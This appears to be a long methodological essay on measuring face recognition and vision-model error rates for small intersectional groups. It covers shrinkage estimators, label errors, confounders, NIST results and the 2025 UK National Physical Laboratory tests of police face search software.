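For a very small group, the correction is the least reliable part of the estimate. If people check only ten images and agree with the machine on all of them, the estimated error of the correction is zero, which is the same way the Wald interval fails.

A machine that labels lighter faces well and darker faces badly needs a different correction for each, so the correction shouldn't be averaged over all groups, even though averaging would use more data. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore use the other groups only to learn how to convert machine scores into estimates of human labels. They then correct the converted scores with the target group's own labels, which keeps that group's interval valid in large samples even if the conversion is wrong for that group. They proved that this helps only if the relationship between scores and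 labels is curved, because a straight-line adjustment adds nothing to a well-chosen λ in large samples.

### Combining machine labels with shrinkage

Newer methods correct each group's estimate with machine labels and then shrink it. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) uses the machine labels both to reduce the noise in each estimate and to provide the value it shrinks the estimate towards.

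Kawano and colleagues measured how much each step contributes. They estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of question from a sample of 932 questions, about 27 per type. The most useful additional information was each question's difficulty, measured by the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly.

| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Raw accuracy in the sample | 8.2 |
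| Raw accuracy, corrected for question difficulty | 7.4 |
| Raw accuracy, shrunk towards a prediction from difficulty | 6.7 |
| Corrected accuracy, shrunk towards that prediction | 6.1 |
| The same, with related question types grouped together | 5.9 |

Shrinking the raw results towards a common average barely helped, probably because accuracy varied so much between question types that the average was a poor guide to any of them. Weak machine labels could make the estimates worse. When Kawano and colleagues used one earlier model's answers with λ fixed at 1, the typical error rose from 8.2 to about 10.6 points. Choosing λ from the data prevented this.

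Image benchmarks could use difficulty in the same way, since many publish results for earlier models. This approach would work less well if the earlier models had all missed the failures that matter for a small group.

### Which methods have researchers tried on images?

The clearest test of shrinkage on images comes from *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024). It combines each group's raw result with a regression prediction, weighting the two by the formula above. On multiple-choice questions for language models, this reduced the average squared error by about 30%. With exactly ten questions per group, the reduction was 19%, far less than the 77% in the worked example, which used groups of 25 and assumed very similar true rates.

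They then applied the method to CLIP, the model that matches images with text, on about 30 image datasets, and found that it helped there too. The groups in these datasets, which cover subjects such as cars, flowers, traffic signs and tissue samples, were not social groups.

| Method | Source of additional information | Tried on images? |
|---|---|---|
| Foulds and colleagues | regression on attributes | no: census and court data |
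| Herlihy and colleagues | attributes and clinical features | no: hospital records and speech |
| Khodak and colleagues | attributes and other customers | no: hospital records, census data and speech |
| van Breugel and colleagues | artificial test cases | no: medical and financial tables |
| Fogliato and colleagues | regression on group features | yes: general image datasets |
| *Prediction-Powered Inference* | machine labels | yes: galaxies |
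| *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* | machine labels and other groups | yes: galaxies |
| Kawano and colleagues | machine labels, difficulty and other groups | no: language models |

None of these tests estimated a vision system's error rates for combined social groups. Herlihy and colleagues cite more closely related work from 2022 by Chouldechova and others, which measures bias in face recognition when some or all identity labels are missing. The evidence for using shrinkage on faces still comes mainly from other kinds of data.

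### When shrinkage hides the failure

Shrinkage works badly when a classifier fails on one group in a way it doesn't fail on any other. In Gender Shades, the Face++ classifier misclassified 34.5% of darker women, but adding the separate effects of gender and skin tone predicts an error rate of only 5.9%.

Suppose an evaluator had tested 25 darker women and found nine errors, or 36%. If τ is three points and the sampling variance is calculated from the overall error rate of 10%, the weight *w* is 0.2. The estimate falls to 12%, with a model-based 95% interval of about 7% to 17%, while the Wilson interval from the 25 women alone is 20% to 55%. Shrinkage therefore produces a result close to the average, even though the raw data already show a serious failure.

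Estimating τ from the data would not help much if the group is a small part of the test set. Suppose 25 people out of 5,000 have an error rate 26 points above the average. The formula that Herlihy and colleagues derive for simple shrinkage weights groups by size, so τ would rise only from 3 points to about 3.5. The estimate for darker women would still be below 14%.

The methods are designed to reduce the average error over all groups, so they can produce a large error for one tiny group while slightly improving the estimates for many others. That tiny group is often the one an intersectional evaluation is meant to find. Fogliato and colleagues advise against minimizing the average error if only some of the groups are of interest. Their intervals have a similar limitation, because they guarantee 95% coverage only on average across groups. The interval for an unusual group can miss its true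 rate far more than 5% of the time.

Shrinkage also makes the differences between groups look too small. In the first example, with groups of 25, the standard deviation would be about six points for the raw estimates and about 1.5 for the shrunken ones, compared with three for the true rates. Khodak and colleagues warn that this could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. Evaluators should therefore not calculate a disparity summary from the shrunken estimates.

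*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found the problem in simulated school assessments. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, a category that FairFace dropped for lack of images, averaged about two per state. Relying heavily on data from other students improved the coverage of the intervals for this group, but it increased the error of the group's estimates when the other students differed from it.

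### Can the evaluator guard against this?

One safeguard is to give every combination its own term in the model, so that its estimate can depart from what its separate attributes predict. The models from Foulds, Herlihy, Khodak and their colleagues all do this. With enough data, the term lets a group's estimate approach its raw result. But the models also shrink this term, almost to zero for a tiny group. If a group of six has three errors, the overall rate is 8% and τ is three points, the estimate is 11%, although the group's raw rate is 50%.

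Checks of fit can reveal that a model is wrong. Herlihy and colleagues tried their test on artificial data with known patterns. It correctly detected an interaction that lowered the rate of positive predictions by 27 points for white patients in one age band. It detected none in data where only age mattered or where age and race had separate effects. In a fourth dataset, performance depended only on how many diagnoses patients had, but the test still reported an interaction between age and race (p < 0.001). These tests also assess all the interaction terms together, so a large deviation in one tiny group may barely affect the result.

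Kawano and colleagues developed a form of cross-validation that estimates each method's error without knowing the true rates. In one sample of chatbot ratings, it ranked seven methods in the same order as their true errors. It is a good way to choose between raw and shrunken estimates for an evaluation as a whole. But the score is an average over groups, so a method can score well and still give a badly wrong estimate for one of them.

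The simplest safeguard is to publish the raw result, its interval and the number of people next to the shrunken estimate. For the 25 darker women, a reader would see a raw 36% next to a shrunken 12% and know that the model's estimate went against strong evidence. For the group of six, the reader would see 50% and 11%, with a raw interval of 19% to 81%. The reader would know that the 11% came mostly from the model, but not which figure was closer to the truth.

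No analysis can make up for so little data. If the true error rate in the group of six were 40%, five times the overall rate, a one-sided test at the 5% level would have only a 46% chance of detecting the difference. Testing four more people from the group would raise that chance to 83%.

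## What errors remain when the sample is large?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on far more people than any vision test described so far. For a study published in 2019, NIST used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from working databases of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. At this scale, sampling error is small for most groups, even combined ones. A measured gap can still be wrong if people have the wrong group labels, if one group's photographs are worse, or if the people in the test differ from those who will encounter the system.

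### NIST's results for combined groups

The records included each person's age and sex, but only the mugshots were labeled with race. For the other photographs, NIST (2019) used country of birth as a proxy for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. False positive (false match) rates differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative (false non-match) rates often differed by a factor of less than 3.

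NIST continues to test algorithms that developers submit, and its *FRTE Demographics* describes the method for comparing one photograph with another. NIST sets a single threshold for each algorithm, the similarity score above which two photographs count as the same person, so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. It then compares high-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions give 50 combined groups.

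NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives more detailed results for one algorithm. Its false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The rate for the Nigerian women is about 220 times the rate for the Polish men. If false matches are independent, measuring a rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value takes about 100 false matches, or 7,200 comparisons at a rate of 1 in 72 and 1.6 million at 1 in 16,000. A 10% uncertainty in either rate could not explain a 220-fold difference.

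*Face Recognition*, a June NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), breaks down the same algorithm's results by country for men aged 20 to 35. The false match rate was about 1 in 24,000 for Polish men, 1 in 2,700 for Korean men, 1 in 1,600 for Vietnamese men and 1 in 1,550 for Ghanaian men. NIST doesn't explain why the figure for Polish men differs from the earlier 1 in 16,000 at the same threshold, but the discrepancy is small compared with the differences between groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* treats as open whether performance differs between nationalities within a region, and for this algorithm it does differ between Korean and Vietnamese men.

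Other algorithms have more similar error rates across groups. For one that NIST tested, no group's false positive rate in database searches was more than three times the rate for eastern European women. But Singal (2026) found in September that the differences persisted (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). The newest algorithms for estimating age from a face do have smaller disparities, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

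The gap between groups also depends on the type of error. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports 2022 results in which NIST divided the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. For most algorithms, the ratio was between 1 and 2 for false non-matches but ranged from about 6 to over 300 for false matches.

Even a very large test can include few people from some combined groups. In a March 2026 test of iris recognition, NIST had 311,452 observations but left out some combinations of sex and race because they had too few people.

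### How wrong labels hide a failure

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images from a large group and 50 from a small one. The system's error rate is 2% on the large group and 30% on the small one. The annotators wrongly label 100 images from the large group as belonging to the small group, which then appears to have 150 images. The 50 correctly labeled images account for 15 errors and the 100 mislabeled ones for two, so the small group's measured error rate is 17/150, or about 11%.

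The annotators labeled 99% of the large group correctly, but two-thirds of the images they assigned to the small group belong to the large one. Mislabeling members of the small group does less damage. If the annotators had put ten of them in the large group, the large group's rate would hardly have changed, and the small group would have lost some data.

The wrong labels also make the result look more precise. With correct labels, the Wilson interval for the small group is 19% to 44%. With the extra 100 images, it is 7% to 17%, which is narrower but excludes the true rate. If every count in the example were ten times as large, the interval would shrink to about 10% to 13% and still exclude the true rate.

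Let *q* be the share of images in the labeled group that really belong there, *p* the system's error rate for them, and *r* its error rate for the others. Then

measured rate = *q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × *r*.

Combining attributes tends to lower *q*, because a person is in the right cell only if every label is right. If annotators get each of three attributes right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they put only 86% of people in the right cell.

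Label errors affect false match rates differently, because each comparison involves two people. Suppose a tenth of the men in a group labeled "Ghanaian" were really Polish. Only 81% of the comparisons would then be between two Ghanaians. In Grother's results, Ghanaian and Polish men matched each other at most about once in a million comparisons. The measured rate would fall from 1 in 1,550 to about 1 in 1,900.

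Errors in identity labels can hide part of the disparity between groups. Grother points out that a database may list one person under two identities. When the system correctly matches that person's photographs, the test counts a false match. If each of two groups had 50 such pairs among 1.6 million comparisons, the count would rise from 100 to 150 in a group with a true rate of 1 in 16,000. In a group with a rate of 1 in 72, the same 50 would be added to about 22,000. The ratio between the groups' rates would fall from about 220 to 150. Twins also produce unusually high similarity scores, but a match between twins is a real error because the system has confused two people.

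### Whose labels should an evaluator use?

Official records contain mistakes too. In the database that NIST uses to test searches, about 1,000 of 350,000 people have photographs recorded under more than one sex. NIST suggests that these people changed their self-reported sex or that someone made a typing error.

Self-reported labels, which FHIBE uses, are the best evidence of how people identify. But they may not describe what the camera records, since two people who report the same race can have very different skin tones. Annotators' perceptions are closer to what the image shows and to how strangers might treat the person, but annotators can disagree, and lighting can change how dark someone's skin looks. The Federation of American Scientists notes that researchers don't yet know which aspects of appearance cause the differences in face recognition. Evaluators need self-reported labels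 to test whether a system works for people who identify as Black women, and a measurement of skin tone to test whether it works on dark skin.

Software can label millions of images cheaply, but it may fail on the same people as the system under test. Suppose a gender classifier calls 30 out of 100 darker-skinned women male. The evaluator takes the gender labels from another classifier, which makes the same mistake on 20 of those 30 and labels the other 80 women correctly. The evaluation then counts the 20 mislabeled women as correctly classified men. The measured error rate for darker-skinned women is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, instead of 30%.

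### Correcting for uncertain labels

An evaluator with only uncertain labels can calculate how much those labels might distort a result. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) developed a method for doing this with health data in *De-Biasing the Bias*, since records of race are often missing or unreliable. A common substitute for those records combines a patient's surname with the racial makeup of the neighborhood to estimate the probability that the patient belongs to each of six groups. Someone with a 70% probability of being Hispanic then counts as 0.7 of a person in the Hispanic results.

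These probabilities can be wrong, and the resulting bias depends on whom they are wrong about. Let *m* be the measured error rate in a group, *e* the error rate in the whole test set, and *s* the group's true share of the test set. For each person, the labeling error is the assigned probability minus the truth, which is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. If ε is the average labeling error among people the system gets wrong, and ε′ the average among those it gets right, then in large samples

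bias = [ (1 − *m*) × *e* × ε − *m* × (1 − *e*) × ε′ ] / *s*.

The formula also works for ordinary labels, which are probabilities of 0 or 1. In the example with 100 wrong labels, the system gets 215 images wrong, two of which have the wrong label, so ε is 2/215, or 0.93%. It gets 9,835 right, 98 of which have the wrong label, so ε′ is just under 1%. The bias is −18.7 percentage points, which equals the difference between the measured 11.3% and the true 30%. These small labeling errors cause a large bias because the formula divides by *s*, and the small group makes up only 0.5% of the test set.

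Nobody can calculate ε and ε′ without the true labels, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis. The evaluator chooses a plausible range for each, calculates the corrected rate at the ends of those ranges, and uses a bootstrap to account for sampling error. The correction should subtract the bias from the rate, but the paper describes adding it, which appears to be a sign error.

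A simpler version uses the share of correct labels, *q*. If between a quarter and half of the 150 images really belong to the small group, and the system's error rate for the others is 2%, the group's true error rate is between 21% and 39%. Checking a random sample of the labels would narrow this range. The calculation assumes that the mislabeled people are typical of the large group. This may be wrong if annotators mislabeled them because they were hard to see, since the system may also fail more often on such images.

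### Lighting, pose and other confounders

Even with perfect labels, a gap may be due to a confounder rather than the attribute that defines the groups. A confounder is another factor that differs between the groups and also affects the error rate. Suppose a system has an error rate of 2% in good light and 20% in poor light, whoever is in the photograph. If 10% of group A's photographs and 50% of group B's have poor light, the measured error rates are 3.8% and 11%.

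The evaluator can adjust for lighting by calculating each group's error rate separately in good and poor light, then averaging the two rates with the same weights for both groups. In this example, the adjustment removes the gap. Whether to adjust depends on why the lighting differs. If the evaluator happened to take group B's photographs from a worse source, the adjustment corrects a distortion. But if the product's own camera underexposes darker skin, the adjustment hides the product's failure, because group B's members would still face an 11% error rate.

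NIST attributes some false negatives to underexposure of dark skin and to cameras that operators don't adjust for very tall or short people, which changes the angle of the face. The differences in false matches are harder to attribute to photography, because NIST finds them even in good frontal portraits. Poor images can still affect the false match rate. Grother shows that it rises when faces turn away from the camera, and very low resolution can make different people look alike to an algorithm.

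Age confounds comparisons between regions. False match rates are often higher for older people, so a region with more older people in its test set could appear worse even if each age group had the same rate in every region. NIST avoids this in its one-to-one tests by comparing people within the same age group, but its database search tests group people only by sex and region.

The searches also show that the test itself can create a gap. In a search, the system compares a photograph with everyone in a database, called the gallery. The more similar people the gallery contains, the more chances there are of a false match. NIST's gallery has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. In NIST's examples, false positives were about 200 times as common in searches for East Asian women as in searches for eastern European women, and about 19 times as common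 in searches for West African women. Dividing each group's rate by the number of people from that group in the gallery reduces the first ratio to about 60 and raises the second to about 50.

The adjusted ratios are better for judging how well an algorithm tells people apart, while the unadjusted ones show how often people from each group would be at risk of a false match in this gallery. The adjustment assumes that people from different regions rarely match each other and that the algorithm compares the photograph with each person in the gallery separately. NIST warns that some algorithms don't make separate comparisons.

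Adjusting for a factor divides the data into smaller groups, just as adding an attribute does. Three levels of lighting and three head angles would divide a group of 50 people into nine combinations, with fewer than six people in each on average.

Medical images raise a similar problem. Suppose a system finds 95% of advanced tumors and 60% of early ones, regardless of the patient's group. If 70% of the tumors in one group are advanced, compared with 30% in another, the system finds 84.5% of the first group's tumors and 70.5% of the second's. The first group may have more advanced tumors because its members wait longer for a scan, in which case the system would look better for the group with worse access to care.

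In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately represent populations that differ because of real-world disparities. They recommend that evaluators state their assumptions about what causes the differences and use those assumptions to decide which factors to adjust for.

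### Who is missing from the sample?

Pfohl and colleagues also warn that if the way people enter a dataset is biased, both unadjusted and adjusted comparisons can be invalid unless the evaluator makes assumptions about that process. Suppose 40% of a population is willing to join a study, and a system's error rate is 5% for them and 15% for everyone else. The population's error rate is then 11%. With 100,000 volunteers, the 95% interval would run from about 4.9% to 5.1%, which is accurate for volunteers but almost six points below the population's rate.

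Weighting can correct for recruiting too few older people, but not for an unmeasured difference between people who took part and people of the same age, sex and race who didn't.

NIST's data have similar limits. Its photographs of Nigerians show people who had contact with US immigration authorities, and these people may differ from other Nigerians. NIST excludes countries such as France, Britain and the United States from its analysis by country of birth because migration makes birthplace a poor guide to ethnicity there. Its results for Nigerian women are therefore not direct estimates for Black women born in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists also says that Black Americans may have a different range of physical traits from people in East Africa.

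The test photographs also differ from those in many police searches. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a face recognition system matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. A false match rate measured on good frontal portraits does not estimate the rate for such pictures, even when the interval around it is narrow.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Researchers can avoid many confounders by making the images themselves. They generate a face, change one attribute, such as skin tone, and keep the pose, lighting and background the same. If the system's answer changes, those factors did not cause the change. Balakrishnan and colleagues used this approach to test gender classifiers.

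Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) extended it to face recognition in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. They created 10,200 artificial faces and combined them into 48,000 pairs. Artificial faces have no true identity, so the researchers asked people whether the two faces in a pair looked like the same person. They collected 555,000 judgments, including ratings of individual attributes. The three research models they tested were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces.

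Later studies applied the idea to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. For *SocialCounterfactuals* (2024), Howard, Madasu and colleagues used an image generator to produce sets of images that show the same kind of subject, such as a person in a given occupation, but vary two social attributes at once, such as race and gender. The collection has about 171,000 captioned images. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), Howard, Fraser and colleagues collected more than 57 million responses to such images from several models. They found that perceived race, gender and physical characteristics could significantly affect how often the models produced toxic text, stereotypes or words associated with competence.

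These totals overstate the amount of independent evidence. In the face recognition study, each face appears in about nine pairs on average. Many faces are also variants of one another and so are not independent observations, which can make the effective sample size far smaller than the number of images. If the 57 million responses covered all 171,000 images, there were more than 300 responses per image on average. Repeated questions about the same picture average out the randomness in a model's answers, but they don't show whether the result would hold for other people or scenes.

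The evaluator should therefore treat each starting face, with all its variants, as one unit. Suppose researchers make a lighter and a darker version of 200 faces. The system fails on both versions of ten faces, on only the darker version of 18, and on only the lighter version of six. Its error rates are 14% for the darker versions and 8% for the lighter ones, a gap of six points. Only the 24 faces with different results contribute to the gap. If *b* is the number of faces that fail only in the darker version, *c* the number that fail only in the lighter one, and *n* the number of starting faces, the standard error of the gap is

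√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*.

This gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 1 to 11 points. Treating the 400 images as independent would give a standard error of 3.1 points and an interval that just includes zero. Pairing reduces the standard error because both versions of a face share whatever else makes it easy or difficult.

The method works only if the edit changes nothing else. An image generator learns from real photographs, in which attributes occur together, so making a face look more feminine may also lengthen the hair or add makeup. Human raters can catch such changes but may miss subtle ones that affect the system. The generator may also draw some groups less realistically, in which case the system could be responding to flaws in the images.

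Even a perfect edit that changes skin tone but keeps the facial structure, hair and clothing measures only the effect of skin tone. Real groups differ in several of these at once, and cameras may photograph them differently. A system could therefore perform equally well on lighter- and darker-skinned versions of artificial faces and still fail more often on darker-skinned women in use.

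## What did the 2025 test of Britain's police face search show?

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, they can search for the face among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The searches use Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5 software. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the software, and published the results in December 2025.

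Searches for Black women produced false matches far more often than searches for Black men or White people. That finding is solid, even though the test included only 60 Black women. The evidence is much weaker for claims about women in general and for the claim that a replacement algorithm has no bias.

### 401 people and 180,000 custody photographs

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test on 401 people from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. They stated their own ethnicity and gender. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) had already tested NEC's software on the same people for London's Metropolitan Police. Each person had about ten photographs, including selfies, phone pictures and custody-style portraits. The laboratory searched for these people among roughly 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000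 from each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups.

The software scores each photograph in the database for similarity to the search photograph and returns those that score above a threshold. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the person in the search photograph. With no threshold, the software ranked that other photograph first in all but three of these searches. In the other 3,914 searches, the database had no photograph of the person, so anyone the software returned was a false match. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one person.

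The table shows this rate at a threshold of 0.8. The last column is an estimate that assumes an average number of searches per person in every group.

| Group | People | False positive rate | Standard error | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 2.6 points | about 58 |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0.3 | about 2 |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 0.9 | about 16 |
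| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 2.2 | about 23 |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 0.1 | about 1 |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0 |
| Everyone, including mixed and other | 401 | 2.7% | 0.5 | about 106 |

Black women were 15% of the participants but accounted for more than half of the false positives. Their false positive rate was 9.5 percentage points higher than that of Black men. Combining the two groups' standard errors gives a standard error of 2.6 points for this gap, so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 15 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but its true size could be about 50% smaller or larger than observed.

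If the laboratory had treated every search as independent, the interval would have been too narrow. About 586 searches were for Black women, and at a rate of 9.9%, that many independent searches would give a standard error of 1.2 points. The reported standard error is twice that because searches for the same woman tend to have the same outcome, which reduces the effective sample size to about 130.

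### One false positive among White people

For White people as a whole, the rate was 0.04%. That is less than one false positive in their roughly 1,640 searches, which is possible only if the laboratory calculated a rate for each person and then averaged the rates. One false positive in about 15 searches for one of the 168 White participants would give 0.04%. The reported standard error, also 0.04%, fits this explanation, because the standard error equals the rate when only one person in a group has any false positives. The p-value of 0.320 for White women against White men fits too, because the laboratory's test gives that value in the same case.

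Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women. This ratio is unstable because it depends on a single false match in about 800 searches for White women. Without that match, the ratio would have been infinite, and a second would have roughly halved it. Even if the searches are independent, an exact 95% interval for White women's false positive rate runs from 0.003% to 0.7%, so the rate for Black women could be from 14 to about 3,000 times as high. The estimated difference between the two rates is much more precise, at 9.8 percentage points with an interval from about 5 to 15.

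### Why the threshold matters

The laboratory wanted a threshold that was within the range police might use and would show differences large enough to matter. It chose 0.8 because differences in false positives were visible there, but were too small to reach statistical significance at 0.85.

| Threshold | True matches found, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, Black men | Gap | False positives, White women |
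|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2 | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 32.3 | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 44.8 | 14.9% |

Choosing a threshold because it shows a difference can exaggerate that difference. Here the gap grows steadily as the threshold falls, so it is not peculiar to 0.8. But the 9.5-point figure applies only to that threshold, and a reader who saw only the row for 0.9 would conclude that there was no gap. The ratio shrinks as the threshold falls. False positives were about 25 times as common for Black women as for Black men at 0.8, but less than three times as common at 0.7.

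A high threshold makes the software miss more people who are in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, it missed 17% of the true matches for Black men, 10% for Black women and 2% for Asian people.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use. According to the Home Office's summary, the chance of finding a true match at the operational setting is over 99%. In the test, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 or lower, so police probably use a threshold at which the gap on these photographs is at least nine points. The summary describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances" and gives no figures for it.

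### From the test database to the real one

A false match can make the person in the custody photograph a suspect, but does little harm to the person in the security camera picture. The laboratory therefore also examined whose photographs the software returned. It weighted the searches by arrest figures and used a threshold of 0.7. Black women were about 1% of the people arrested but 9% of the false matches that ranked first. White men were 69% of the people arrested and 29% of those false matches.

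With equal numbers of searches for every group, Black women accounted for 37% of the false matches and White men for 4%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people police search for can affect the results more than the algorithm's bias does. This is true of the totals, but the share of false matches for Black women in the database was still about nine times their share of arrests.

These calculations use the test database, in which all six groups are equally large. If the real database follows the arrest figures, it has about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 13 million of White men, more than 400 times as many. Each additional photograph of a similar person is another chance of a false match, as NIST's searches showed. In real use, the false positive rate could therefore rise much more for White men than for Black women, and the gap between them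 could shrink or even reverse. The test is good evidence that the software is worse at telling Black women apart, but it does not measure how often a police search for a person from each group returns the wrong people.

Real searches also start from worse pictures than the laboratory's photographs, which were in focus and mostly showed people facing the camera, although the lighting was often uneven. The laboratory warns that police may need different thresholds for images of different quality.

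### Twelve tests and no correction

The laboratory made six main comparisons for true matches, at a threshold of 0.9, and the same six for false positives, at 0.8. The table gives the p-values.

| Comparison | True matches | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.146 | 0.025 |
| Asian, Black and White people | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Asian women and Asian men | 0.062 | 0.339 |
| Black women and Black men | 0.051 | below 0.001 |
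| White women and White men | 0.421 | 0.320 |
| Four age bands | 0.281 | 0.005 |

Five of the 12 p-values are below 0.05. The laboratory acknowledges the multiple-testing problem but warns that corrections can hide real differences. It says corrections "were not needed in this evaluation" but doesn't give a reason. If no group differed from any other, 12 uncorrected tests would produce an average of 0.6 p-values below 0.05.

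The Bonferroni limit for 12 tests is 0.05/12, or 0.0042. Both comparisons of ethnic groups meet this limit, as does the difference in false positives between Black women and Black men. The overall difference in false positives by age has a p-value of 0.005, which misses the Bonferroni limit but passes under Holm's less strict method, where the limit for the fourth-smallest p-value is 0.0056. The overall difference in false positives by gender fails under both methods.

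The gender result is also misleading. The false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, but without the 60 Black women, the women's rate would have been about 1.2%. There was almost no gender gap among White people, and among Asian people the men had the higher rate, though that difference could easily be chance. Reports that the software is biased against women therefore make a failure on Black women look like one that affects all women.

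The false positive rate among the Black women may also vary by age, since people aged 21 to 29 had the highest rate of any age band, at 5.2%. The laboratory did not publish results for age, gender and ethnicity combined. Sixty women split into four age bands would leave about 15 in each.

### When "not significant" counts as "equitable"

The laboratory calls a system equitable if any one of three conditions holds: performance does not vary between groups, the variation is not statistically significant, or the variation has no real consequences for the people affected. The second condition makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. If the laboratory had tested 15 Black women and 13 Black men, a quarter of the actual numbers, and found the same rates of 9.9% and 0.4%, the standard error of the gap would have doubled to 5.2 points and the p-value would have been about 0.09. The 9.5-point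 gap would then have counted as equitable.

A later test shows that software can pass this rule on very little evidence. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that compares faces in live street video with a watchlist. The participants, from the same group of 401, had walked past police cameras about ten times each. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, three of them triggered a false alert against a watchlist of 180,000 photographs: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. The laboratory judged the software equitable at this threshold because the differences were not significant. But one Black woman among the three is also about what we would expect if Black women were three times as likely as everyone else to trigger a false alert.

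At a threshold of 50, the system produced more false alerts, the differences became significant, and the verdict changed to "not equitable". The false alert rate for the worst group also exceeded one in 1,000, the maximum that police guidance suggests for most live deployments. The verdict therefore changed partly because performance was worse and partly because there were enough errors to compare. This time, the laboratory called a correction for multiple tests "beyond the scope" of its report.

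The official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, reports that the differences at 55 and 63 were not statistically significant. In its press release, Corsight AI (2026) goes further and presents the test as confirming "consistent results across diverse real-world use cases".

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office plans to replace Cognitec's software with an algorithm from Idemia. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test makes a narrower claim, that at some settings the algorithm shows no significant variation between groups.

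The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same 401 people and a database of the same size. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found every true match and returned no false ones. Cognitec's software had no such threshold. Idemia's false positive rates also varied less between groups. At a threshold where its overall false positive rate was 2%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.5% for White people. At a threshold of 0.8, Cognitec's overall rate was 2.7%, with 9.9% for Black women and 0.04% for White people.

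But the laboratory found significant differences outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, the algorithm found 90.2% of true matches for Black women and 95.3% for Black men (p = 0.04). At a threshold of 2010, people under 42 had more false positives than older people. The spokesperson's statement is therefore wrong unless it refers to particular settings.

Whether the results at 2010 are statistically significant also depends on the choice of test. Black women had a false positive rate of 9.1% and Black men 3.6%, with standard errors of 2.3 and 1.1 points. The laboratory had compared these two groups directly for Cognitec. For Idemia, it first tested all six groups of ethnicity and gender together, found a p-value of 0.068, and did not go on to compare pairs. This reasonably protects against multiple testing but makes the two reports hard to compare. A direct comparison for Idemia gives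 a gap of 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 10.5 and a p-value of about 0.03, so the gap would have been significant under the approach used for Cognitec.

With a standard error of 2.5 points, a direct comparison would miss a true gap of five points about half the time. A true gap would have to be about seven points to be detected 80% of the time.

### What could the test have missed at the best setting?

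Police would presumably use a threshold between 3052 and 3981, where nobody had a false match. The observed gap between Black women and Black men is zero there, and so is its estimated standard error, but the true gap may not be zero. With no false positives in 586 searches for Black women, the upper Wilson limit on their false positive rate is 0.65% if the searches are independent. If all searches for the same woman always had the same outcome, the sample would be 60 women and the limit would be 6%. The test is therefore consistent with a false positive rate for Black women that is up to 0.65 points higher than the rate for Black men under the first assumption, or up to about 6 points higher under the second. The limit is probably closer to 0.65 points, because dependence tends to matter less when false matches are rare.

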